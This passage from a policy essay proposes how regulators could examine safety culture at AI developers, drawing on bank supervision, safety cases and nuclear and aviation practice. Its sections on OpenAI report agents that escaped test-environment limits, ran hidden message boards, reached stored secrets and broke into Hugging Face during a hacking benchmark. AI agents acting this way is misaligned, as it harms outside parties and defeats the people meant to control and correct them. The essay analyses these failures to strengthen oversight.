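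Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard. It amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and given the confusion among staff, it may have been a clarification. But examiners should ask why a company loosens a requirement just as it begins to apply.

Karnofsky defends the February rewrite by arguing that Anthropic can describe risks more honestly when an unwelcome conclusion doesn't trigger a penalty it considers unreasonable. Williams and Freund agree that admitting constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow, but they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. An outside party will review its procedures about once a year but will not assess whether its models are safe.

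The markers of safety culture conflict here. In his 2024 article, Karnofsky suggested judging companies partly by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they resolve open questions. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists eight revisions since September 2023, which looks good by his measure but worrying to anyone who values kept commitments. Because the number of revisions can't settle this, examiners would do better to trace each one as they would any other decision, by finding out who wanted it, who objected and what the company was about to be required to do.

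By this standard, the February rewrite shows some good signs. Karnofsky had argued for it openly inside the company for about a year, and Anthropic published its reasons and a record of changes. An examiner still could not tell from this whether the new policy is safer.

The law gives only modest protection against developers changing the standard they are judged by. METR (2026) notes that SB 53 and other American state laws make a developer's published framework binding. But SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic meets such laws through a separate compliance document.

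### Yardsticks from outside

Examiners could instead use the culture measure in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which gives seven examples of a healthy risk culture. One is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports "appropriately". This is close to what culture examiners want to know, but the number of reports is hard to interpret, because few reports may mean that staff are content or that they are afraid. The Code also lets each company define how much risk is acceptable. But it requires companies to keep track of their key decisions on risk and show them to the AI Office on request, so officials could check positive staff survey results against what happened to particular warnings.

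A safety case deals with the risk itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes it, an internal or outside reviewer tests it, and everyone assumes the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise. The developer must show that it followed its framework and explain why following the framework makes the system safe enough.

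That explanation would draw on the same disputed expertise. In one example, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. Observation alone could not show that a risk was below this threshold, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years without such an event. Their sample argument instead relies on the model being too weak to cause serious harm. By 2026, Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument of this kind about biology. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They also note that critics think safety cases create false assurance, although most practitioners in other industries consider them effective.

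Supervisors could borrow a standard based on learning from nuclear power and aviation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made the term "safety culture" widely known after the Chernobyl accident. In *Safety culture*, the IAEA's advice on radiation protection includes spreading knowledge of past accidents and rewarding staff for safety proposals. Aviation adds the idea of a "just culture", in which employers do not punish honest mistakes but still act on gross negligence. Principles published by the European Union Agency for Railways (2022) state that internal rules alone are not enough to create a just culture, and recommend supporting staff who face outside proceedings over something they reported.

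These habits are harder to build at an AI developer. Pilots share the danger with their passengers and regularly hear about small failures, whereas the worst harms from an AI model would fall mostly on people outside the company and might come with little warning.

### One finding, four verdicts

Suppose examiners learn that testers at a developer recorded twelve objections in a year, all claiming that the company's biology tests understated what its models could do. Managers rejected all twelve, giving written reasons for each, and nobody ever reran a test the way the testers had asked. The company also raised the test score at which it would add safeguards. Its next model scored between the old threshold and the new one, and the company released it.

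| Yardstick | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | Pass | The score was below the threshold in force |
| Culture measure in the EU Code | Probably a pass | Staff objected freely and managers replied, though examiners could dispute whether they acted "appropriately" |
| Safety case | Not yet safe enough to release | The company has not justified the new threshold or shown that its tests are accurate |
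| Nuclear and aviation safety culture | Fail | The company did not use the objections to find out whether its tests were wrong |

The last verdict is the most useful to a culture examiner because it doesn't depend on the objectors being right, and the company could respond by rerunning a few of the tests. The safety-case verdict matters more for the public, but specialists would have to reach it. If the supervisor used only the first two yardsticks, it would tell the company that its culture was fine.

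### Whether the markers predict anything

All of this assumes that companies with good process markers have fewer serious failures, which nobody appears to have established for AI developers. Researchers could test this assumption by having examiners score each team on those markers before a release, then counting serious incidents and near misses afterward. They would need to allow for differences in how capable and widely used the models were.

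Researchers could not rely on developers to report near misses. A team that handles bad news well will report more of them, so the healthiest teams might look the most dangerous. Embedded evaluators or automatic logs would have to detect near misses independently. The incident reports required by the EU's Code would help, because they must include an analysis of causes and any pattern of near misses. But after an accident, somebody can nearly always find a memo that predicted it, so researchers would also have to look for warnings that were ignored before releases that went well.

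The small number of developers is a serious obstacle to testing whether these markers predict near misses. Suppose near misses follow 30% of releases by teams with poor markers and 10% of releases by teams with good ones. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 62 releases from each kind of team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five developers making six releases a year each would need about four years to produce that many, if half the releases came from each kind of team. If the rates were instead 10% and 5%, it would take about 29 years. These rates are invented, and real studies would probably take longer because releases by the same company tend to resemble each other.

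A quicker experiment would be to plant a known fault in a safety test, with the consent of a few senior people, and watch whether anyone reports it and whether the warning reaches whoever decides on the release. Repeating this across teams would show within months whether warnings get through more often in teams with good markers. It would not show that those warnings prevent disasters. But if warnings got lost as often in teams with good markers as in teams with poor ones, supervisors should stop using the markers to grade developers.

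## Examining a research organisation, and the staff this takes

In 2026 OpenAI accidentally ran something like this experiment. In late May an internal team noticed that AI agents were getting around the limits on their test environment. The company did not understand how much this mattered until July, after agents had broken into Hugging Face.

An examiner using DNB's methods at OpenAI that June might also have missed the warning, because she would have started with the board. Bank examinations assume that large decisions go to a board, that separate risk and compliance staff check them first, and that similar decisions recur. None of these assumptions is safe at an AI developer.

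### Where decisions happen

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A few researchers could settle any of these in a chat thread, without a formal proposal or anyone from a control function present. They may also be the only people able to judge the choice.

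Examiners would therefore depend heavily on informal records. Banks generally forbid staff to discuss business on personal messaging apps, partly so that supervisors can read the messages later. A similar rule would help at an AI developer, although colleagues could still talk privately in person. But a company could use the rule to discourage researchers from consulting outsiders. OpenAI's objection to Signal was already part of its case against the three researchers it dismissed in October. The law would have to exempt conversations with the supervisor from the rule.

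Research teams also change quickly. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superhuman AI, then dissolved it the following May after both its leaders had left. DNB can return to much the same board two years later, but an AI examiner may find that the group she criticised no longer exists. She would have to follow a type of decision, such as whether to stop a test, from one team to the next.

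An examiner also cannot organise her work around releases. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so there would have been no release meeting for her to attend.

AI agents are also taking over some of the work. *The New AI Jobs in Supervision*, a newsletter post about financial regulators, cites the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, who reported writing no code himself for a month. He oversaw 10 to 15 agents, which produced 259 proposed changes to software, whereas most engineers submit 10 to 50 a month. He is not a typical engineer, but if others work this way, fewer people will see each step and be able to object to it. Examiners can ask who wrote an agent's instructions, who reads the alerts about it and who may switch it off. Questions they might ask employees, such as whether they fear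 their manager, aren't useful to ask an agent.

### Following a training run

Most steps of a bank examination have a counterpart at an AI developer. For example, DNB's examiners choose one large decision and trace it. At an AI developer, a training run would often be a better choice than a release, because it starts earlier and involves more of the research staff.

| At a bank | At an AI developer |
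|---|---|
| Read board minutes and organisation charts | Read requests for computing power, alert logs and team chats |
| Trace an acquisition or new product | Trace a training run from approval to shutdown |
| Ask directors to assess themselves | Ask research leads what would make them stop the run |
| Survey employees at all levels | Survey the people involved soon afterwards, before the team changes |
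| Interview directors and managers | Interview those who ran, tested and monitored the model, including any who have left |
| Watch a board meeting | Watch a release meeting and a shift of on-call staff |
| Confront the board with the findings | Confront the research leads as well as the board |

Computing power is scarce, so how a company divides it shows its priorities more reliably than a statement of values. Examiners would compare what safety teams requested with what they received. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it is investing significantly more computing power in monitoring chains of thought, the written reasoning that models produce as they work. Before the break-in, this monitoring had focused on models that helped staff write code rather than on research runs. An examiner could find out whether anyone had proposed wider coverage, how much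 computing power it would have needed and who turned it down.

At the start of a run, she would ask several members of the team separately who could stop it and on what evidence. Different answers would themselves count as a finding.

A disputed evaluation would show how the team handles technical doubt. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while attempting ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An examiner would ask who at OpenAI knew that some tasks might be impossible, and whether anyone had suggested removing them or giving the agents a way to give up.

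A release meeting is the closest equivalent to the board meetings that DNB observes. Examiners could note who brings up the schedule and whether anyone asks the quiet people what they think. But they should also spend time with on-call staff, who may have to decide within minutes whether to interrupt an expensive run. These decisions are harder to rehearse than a meeting because nobody knows when the next alert will come. Alerts also come far more often than acquisitions at a bank, so examiners would soon have several decisions to compare.

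### What people at OpenAI noticed

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan of the company's internal research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and realised that the agents had turned a service for distributing software into a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

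The service crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and began fixing the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although other responders had identified it eight days earlier.

Agents soon built a new board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, after another internal alert.

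Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising a brief by a UN scientific panel, say that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until a July audit. OpenAI's own account suggests a more specific failure. By the end of June, some people had important information that those in charge on 5 July did not have.

The company accepts, with hindsight, that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It has also changed the rule for severe alerts. In June, on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop a test. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

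It is much less clear what staff were thinking. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does not fill the gap, because its scope excluded OpenAI's earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. METR studied the agents in great detail but not the team that had noticed them in May, and nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

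Reporters have supplied some of what is missing. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that, months before the break-in, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. A spokesman told the newspaper that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

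### What an examiner might have found in June

Anything said about this is conjecture. Suppose examiners with full powers had arrived at OpenAI on 1 June and chosen a recent training run to follow.

Examiners would have had a fair chance of hearing about the May observation if they had interviewed the people monitoring that run. Random interviews would have been less reliable. In an invented example where 12 of 300 researchers knew about it, 25 random interviews would have included at least one of them about 66% of the time, or 30% if only four knew. The researcher would still have had to think the episode worth mentioning, and she might have considered it routine, since OpenAI describes cheating by models as a common problem in training. "What has surprised you this month?" would probably have been a better question than "Do you have any safety concerns?"

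Examiners would then have asked what the team did about it. The team might have told nobody, or told the security staff and heard nothing back. Either answer would have helped examiners understand how staff at OpenAI report bad news and respond to it.

A few weeks before on-call staff had to decide whether to stop a test, she could also have asked them what would make them do so. They may have had no clear rule, or worried about delaying a release. The most likely explanation may be that they saw nothing alarming about hacking during a hacking test, which would be an innocent mistake.

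The emails to executives suggest that the schedule mattered. But there is also evidence that OpenAI staff spoke freely at the time. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety committees, that staff could raise concerns and disagree openly until the three of them were dismissed. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. The company disagrees with them about nearly everything else concerning the dismissals, but it too says, in a statement carried by Financial Express, that staff debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms.

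An examiner might therefore have concluded that OpenAI's staff raised concerns readily but that these did not reliably change what the company did. David Robinson, who led its work on safety transparency, later made a similar criticism. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his view that the company fixes problems only once they emerge. But he wrote after the break-in, whereas an examiner in June would have had to pick this pattern out from many others that turned out not to matter.

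Even a correct finding would probably have come too late, because DNB's examiners test their evidence in several rounds before they accept a conclusion, and the attack came only two weeks after the alert of 27 June. Culture examiners would need a rule that any of them who hears of a current danger reports it to technical supervisors the same day. They would have to explain this rule before each interview, and some people would say less as a result. But a supervisor could hardly justify keeping quiet about unauthorised internet access until its report was ready.

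The law should let examiners interview former employees as well as current ones. Two of the three researchers dismissed in October had helped to investigate the break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A right to interview only current employees would have excluded them.

### Psychologists and AI researchers in one team

Psychologists and AI researchers would do better to interview in mixed pairs and sort their findings together. A psychologist working alone at OpenAI in June might have noticed that a researcher laughed as she described an agent leaving notes for other agents, but he would not have known whether the notes mattered. An AI researcher working alone would have understood the notes, but might have shared the interviewee's feeling that models cheat all the time.

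Robinson wants AI companies to learn from safety experts in fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. A supervisor could also hire a few of these experts. Accident investigators are used to working out why a sensible person ignored a signal that looks obvious in hindsight, and they would bring fewer assumptions about what is normal at an AI company.

Software could save examiners some time. *The New AI Jobs in Supervision* predicts that AI agents will shorten bank examinations considerably and let supervisors monitor some practices automatically. It also expects agencies to need "trust engineers" to check that these agents work reliably, and notes that the same skills would help agencies supervise companies' use of AI. At an AI developer, agents could search chat logs for every objection to a run and list those that nobody answered. But METR had trouble with its own analysis agents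 after the break-in, so people would have to check a sample of what the software did not flag. They should also avoid relying on a model made by the company they are examining.

### The size and cost of the teams

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banks, or 120 to 160 people in all. Teams of the same size for five AI developers would need 75 to 100 people. These teams would handle all supervision, including culture.

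Good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year by Thomas's benchmark, but a supervisor would not have to pay everyone that much. If half the staff were AI researchers on $1 million and the rest earned an assumed $250,000, pay for all five teams would total $47 million to $63 million a year.

A culture unit could be much smaller. It might assign each developer a team of two psychologists, two AI researchers and an experienced bank examiner. A central group of eight, including accident investigators and lawyers, would challenge the teams' findings and help any team that was short of people.

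| | Staff | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Culture unit for five developers | 33 | About $16 million |
| Full supervision, half the staff AI researchers | 75–100 | $47–63 million |
| Full supervision, everyone on $1 million | 75–100 | $75–100 million |

The teams would also need computing power. METR used roughly $400,000 of free credits for its investigation of the break-in. If the culture unit ran two analyses of that size at each developer every year, it would spend another $4 million, bringing its total to about $20 million before rent and security.

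The culture unit would be expensive by the standards of independent evaluators. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, though it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The cost would still be very small for the developers. Split equally, it would come to $4 million a year each, and the leading developers have raised tens of billions.

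Recruiting staff would be harder than funding them. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and Kevin Werbach told CNBC that the field of independent evaluators is "not robust enough right now". Hiring the ten AI researchers the culture unit would need seems achievable, but the full teams would need about 40 to 50.

Thomas proposes that developers lend staff to the committees that draft his industry body's rules. That would be a poor way to staff culture examinations, because a researcher on loan from OpenAI would be interviewing people at Anthropic about their disagreements over an unreleased model. A supervisor could instead offer fixed-term jobs to researchers who want to spend time in public service. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before she joined the company in 2025, so at least some people with the right skills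 will work for a government.

### Keeping the examiners independent

Her career also shows why capture would be a serious danger. Of the two researchers dismissed with her, Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which is now assessing OpenAI. The field is so small that examiners would often be judging former colleagues or possible future employers.

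Some examiners might go easy on a company because they hope to work there or have grown friendly with its staff. METR has said that a related pressure affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. Examiners with a legal right of entry would not have this worry, but they would still want people to talk to them.

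Capture could also bias a supervisor against a company. A supervisor that recruited mostly from safety organisations might hire people who already distrusted the company's leaders and who took every overruled objection as proof that their distrust was justified.

Wills lists remedies that bank and nuclear supervisors have tried, including moving examiners to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they have supervised, hiring people with different views, and appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions. All of these could work at AI developers, but some would have different drawbacks because the industry is small.

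Rotation conflicts with the trust that culture examiners need. Moving a whole team at once would lose most of what it had learned about the developer's staff. A team of five could instead replace one member a year, so that nobody stayed longer than five years and staff would always know four of the five examiners. A rotating examiner would have only four other developers to go to, and after two or three moves she might have friends at most of them. Sending her back to the central group would sometimes be better.

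A cooling-off period would be a bigger sacrifice for an AI researcher than for a bank examiner. An examiner who leaves a bank supervisor can still work at thousands of banks the ban doesn't cover, whereas a ban covering five developers would exclude a researcher from most of the frontier of her field, where two years is a long time. The supervisor could pay researchers during this period. If two of the culture unit's ten AI researchers left each year and each received half pay for two years, four people would be receiving payments at any time, at a cost of $2 million a year. The payments would be worth making to avoid losing good applicants or having researchers go straight to a company they have just examined.

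New recruits would also have to sell any shares in AI developers, and they could not examine their former employer for a few years. With five developers, each recruit could still examine the other four.

Security vetting would further reduce the supply of recruits. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot get the American clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological testing, and many of the best AI researchers in the United States are foreign. Culture examiners would need clearance less often than technical examiners, but anyone who attended a release meeting might hear sensitive test results. At least one psychologist and one AI researcher on each team should therefore be cleared.

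As well as vetting its examiners, a supervisor would need to protect what they learned. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents also got into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An examiner who typed up an interview on a company laptop might expose it to the agents as well as the managers, so she should keep her notes on a machine that neither can reach.

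## Comparing developers when there are only a handful

Once examiners have notes from several developers, they can compare them, as bank supervisors do in horizontal reviews. An examiner who finds that researchers at one developer wait nine days for a reply to an objection can't tell from that alone whether the reply is slow. She could tell if she had figures from thirty developers, but there are only about five.

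### What supervisors gain from comparison

A horizontal review shows supervisors what is normal and which firms are far from it. It also gives a firm a reason to accept a finding. Officials quoted by Starling Insights describe a common standoff in which the supervisor thinks something looks wrong and the bank disagrees. Results from other banks can end the argument because the finding no longer depends on one examiner's opinion. One official says that chief executives may get defensive when told their bank is a "negative outlier", but that boards want to know because they realise managers have information that boards lack.

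Another official announces the topic of a review in advance but not which firms he will visit, so every firm checks its own practices in case he picks it. A supervisor of AI developers could not use this method, because it would visit all five anyway.

Ireland has tried a culture review on a group this small. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Behaviour and Culture of the Irish Retail Banks* (2018) describes how it and DNB examined the executive committees of the country's five main retail banks that year. The banks had wrongly denied many customers mortgages that tracked the European Central Bank's interest rate. Derville Rowland, a director general at the Irish central bank, said in *Why culture matters* that she expected this to cost the banks more than €1 billion. Her review team included behavioural psychologists and experts in conduct, prudential and governance risk.

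The reviewers found that some banks were well ahead of others in putting customers first. Several executive committees spent their time on urgent short-term problems, and senior managers at many banks kept asking executives to settle operational matters. Because these habits appeared at more than one bank, it made sense to look for a common cause, and the central bank suggested a mindset left over from the financial crisis. It gave each bank its own findings and required a plan to address them.

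The reviewers also concluded that all five banks still had far to go, which they could not have learned by comparing the banks only with one another. They knew from the mortgage scandal what harm to look for, and DNB had already examined banks in the Netherlands. An AI supervisor would have less evidence of past harm and less experience from other supervisors to draw on.

### The arithmetic of five firms

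Suppose examiners ask 200 randomly chosen employees of a developer whether they feel safe challenging a release, and half say yes. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200)), which is precise enough to distinguish this developer from one where 70% feel safe.

The examiners also need to know what is usual to say whether 50% is unusually low. The 95% margin of error for an average across *n* firms is *t* × *s* ÷ √*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation between firms (how much they typically differ) and *t* is a multiplier that gets larger as the group gets smaller. The margin is 0.37 standard deviations for thirty firms and 1.24 for five.

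In late 2021 Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, surveyed staff at 18 banks. According to its *No room for complacency on bank risk culture*, the highest and lowest banks differed by 22 to 28 points on four questions about risk management. If the scores follow a bell curve, a range that wide among 18 banks implies a standard deviation of roughly 7 points.

| Firms compared | Margin of error for the average, in standard deviations | The same margin in survey points, if the standard deviation is 7 | Furthest any firm can be from the average, in standard deviations |
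|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±1.24 | ±9 | 1.8 |
| 18 | ±0.50 | ±3 | 4.0 |
| 30 | ±0.37 | ±3 | 5.3 |

If the average of the five developers were 58%, the normal level could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 67%, so the developer at 50% might be close to normal. Surveying more of its staff would hardly help, because a more precise figure for that developer would not narrow the range for the normal level.

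Analysts often call a result an outlier if it is more than two standard deviations from the average. In a group of five, no firm can meet that test, however bad its result, because an extreme score pulls the average towards itself and increases the standard deviation.

If a supervisor uses the average of the five developers to tell a board that its company is abnormal, that average needs a margin of error. The supervisor is making a claim about how developers can be expected to behave, and five companies are a small sample of the ways an AI company could be run. The average needs no margin of error if the supervisor only wants to describe the five developers, because they are the whole industry.

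### Anonymity and competition law

Leaving out names, as DNB does, would hide little among five developers. Each company knows its own score and can subtract it from the total to find the average of the other four. If a supervisor reports that one developer has nobody who can stop a training run, the other four know it isn't them, and their staff probably have friends at the fifth who could confirm it.

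American and European competition law also restricts the sensitive information that the companies may exchange. Authorities worry more when a market has few competitors, because each can easily work out and match its rivals' plans. For many years American agencies offered a safe harbour for certain surveys in health care, which other industries also used as a guide. A third party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, at least five firms had to contribute to each statistic, and none could account for more than a quarter of it. Five developers would have been just enough to meet the minimum, but the agencies withdrew the safe harbour in 2023.

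A supervisor can still collect information under its legal powers, but passing it on can be risky. A finding that a developer rushed its tests to meet a March launch would reveal the launch to rivals. The supervisor could describe the habit of rushing tests and leave out the date, the product and the computing power involved. Developers can generally warn one another about a new attack on their safeguards, but discussing when each of them will release a model is much riskier. An industry body like the one Thomas proposes would need particular care, since its members are competitors and its safety officers would meet regularly. Legislators could give it a narrow exemption for safety information.

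### Shared staff and shared faults

Researchers often move between developers, as Korbak did, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. People take their habits with them, including ideas about which warnings matter, so all five developers might share a fault and none would stand out.

If developers share habits, a small sample also provides less information about the norm. If the scores of any two developers had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), five developers would provide only as much information as about 1.7 unrelated companies (5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5)). Banks can share habits too. A former New York Fed official in the Starling Insights collection recalls that bankers at different firms had worked together on misconduct, which suggested that the behavioural problems were industry-wide.

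### The public ranking

Developers already face one public comparison. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition, from July, uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

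| Company | Score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The average for the five American companies is 1.78, with a margin of error of 0.99, so the norm could lie anywhere from D− to B− on the institute's scale. xAI, which failed, is only 1.4 standard deviations below that average. It failed because the experts graded against an absolute standard. A supervisor that relied on peer comparison alone might have called it unremarkable.

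The index contains a little evidence about culture. One indicator covers whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, based on leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents. The experts found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because it relies on documents, that it can't verify companies' claims, and that a low grade may reflect secrecy rather than poor practice. The grades predate the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

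Mistral, which came last in the safety index, told AFP that the method doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral has an interest in saying so, but its complaint has some basis, since a company can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer. EleutherAI, a research group that also releases open models, complained that a separate transparency index gave too much weight to things companies can fix on paper without really changing. Some of the safety index's indicators also measure agreement with the institute more than safety. Companies can earn credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence.

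Zach Stein-Perlman, who produced a rival scorecard called AI Lab Watch, wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers", though he thought them much better than nothing. He saw the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. A supervisor could reasonably treat the index the same way, as a list of questions to ask each company.

The index also provides evidence that a shared norm can be too low. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. None of the four would look unusual if compared only with the others. Stelling, Murray and colleagues warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that this can reinforce itself,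 because several developers' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so each may relax its standards because the others have.

### What a small group makes possible

At DNB's early pace of about 11 culture examinations a year, a unit could examine each of five developers twice a year. It could also compare how all five handle the same kind of event. For example, when researchers publish a new way around models' safeguards, examiners could trace who at each company heard about it first, how long the news took to reach someone who could act, and why it took longer at some companies than others.

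A single careful case study can show that a practice is feasible, although even five can't establish a norm. If one developer answers every objection within two days and still releases competitive models, its rivals will struggle to argue that this is impossible.

Stelling and colleagues applied this idea to twelve developers' published frameworks, scoring them on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power, finance and other hazardous industries. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's, the highest, was 34%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was wider for governance, where the median was 20% and the best commitments combined would have scored 75%. A supervisor could therefore ask much more of most developers while requiring only commitments that another developer has already made. But these scores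 measure written commitments, and the researchers caution that actual practice may differ.

### Other things to compare

When a developer has few peers, the easiest alternative is to compare it with its own past results. This avoids the objection that the companies are too different, and the results reveal nothing about rivals. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, has surveyed staff at 61 financial institutions and expects repeated surveys to show whether each is improving (APRA 2022). The margin of error is larger for a change than for a single result. With 200 employees in each survey, a developer's score would have to move by about 10 points before examiners could be confident that anything had changed.

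Examiners could also review how quickly a company has dealt with past problems. One official in the Starling Insights collection would check whether a firm noticed each problem as early as it could have and whether the right people resolved it. At OpenAI, 55 days passed between when a team first saw agents using a message board in May and when the company discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Examiners could check whether such delays get shorter.

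The drawback is that a company may start from a very low level. Many of the Irish banks measured their progress against the financial crisis, and the reviewers thought this made them overconfident. A score can also stay the same while something important changes. Anthropic scored 2.64 on the safety index in summer 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, and 2.66 a year later, although it had dropped its pledge to pause in between. (The indicators and the panel also changed somewhat.)

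Examiners could also compare teams within a developer. A company with forty research teams would give them more cases to compare than most horizontal reviews of banks, and every team works under the same policies. In Australia, technology staff were less clear about their responsibilities for risk than people in other parts of the same banks. Executives and non-managers also differed by 8 points on whether it was safe to speak up. Examiners could look for similar gaps at a developer. But in a team of ten, two people changing their answers would move the result by 20 points, so interviews would matter more than the survey. Comparing teams would also miss any fault that starts with the chief executive and affects every team.

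Examiners could compare AI developers with other hazardous industries on habits that do not depend on the technology. For example, they could ask a developer's staff the Australian regulator's question about speaking up, then compare executives' answers with those of junior employees. A 30-point gap would deserve an explanation at a research laboratory as well as at a bank. Examiners would learn less from comparing the number of safety reports at a developer and an airline, because AI researchers and pilots disagree about what counts as an incident.

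Fixed criteria are the best replacement for a norm. Provided experts can agree on them, examiners can apply them without comparing developers, and they would catch a fault that every developer shares. However, they are less persuasive than a norm to a board that thinks the standard is unrealistic. Evidence from inside the company can help persuade such a board. If one team discouraged objections, examiners could tell the board that two other teams in the same company had answered every objection in writing that year and still released their models on time.

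## Sanctions for an industry without capital requirements

A board may accept that evidence and still decide to delay repairs until after the next release. A bank's supervisor can make delay expensive by raising the bank's capital requirement. AI developers have no such requirement, so their supervisor would need another sanction that makes delay expensive.

### The add-on at Commonwealth Bank

In 2018 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) added A$1 billion to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's minimum capital requirement in response to findings that were largely about culture. APRA had launched an inquiry into the bank in August 2017, after a series of scandals. According to APRA, the bank had not learned enough from its mistakes, and it was so collegial that its staff had less opportunity for constructive criticism.

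The add-on required the bank to fund A$1 billion more of its business with shareholders' money instead of debt, but not to pay that amount to anyone. Assuming shareholders expected a return 6 percentage points higher than lenders did, this cost the bank about A$60 million a year. The add-on also lowered the bank's main capital ratio by 0.27 percentage points, to 9.8%, according to *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on*.

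A capital add-on suits culture findings because the supervisor can match its size to the fault and does not have to prove that anybody broke a rule. The bank bears the cost every year until it fixes the fault, so it pays more the longer it delays.

APRA tied Commonwealth Bank's capital add-on to a remediation plan. The bank had 60 days to agree a plan that made named executives accountable for each action, and an independent reviewer approved by APRA would report on progress every three months (Commonwealth Bank, 2018). At the assumed rate, each extra quarter cost the bank A$15 million. The add-on had cost about A$150 million by November 2020, when APRA halved it. Commonwealth Bank (2021) reported that it had completed the plan in September 2021 and now had to show that the changes would last.

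These are small sums for a bank that earned more than A$9 billion in 2018. That year it also agreed to pay A$700 million to settle a money-laundering case, enough to cover the cost of the add-on for more than eleven years. The expense alone probably doesn't explain why the bank spent three years fixing its problems. The add-on was also public, and executives were accountable for their parts of the plan. Nobody can say how much the bank would have changed without the add-on.

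### Seven years at Wells Fargo

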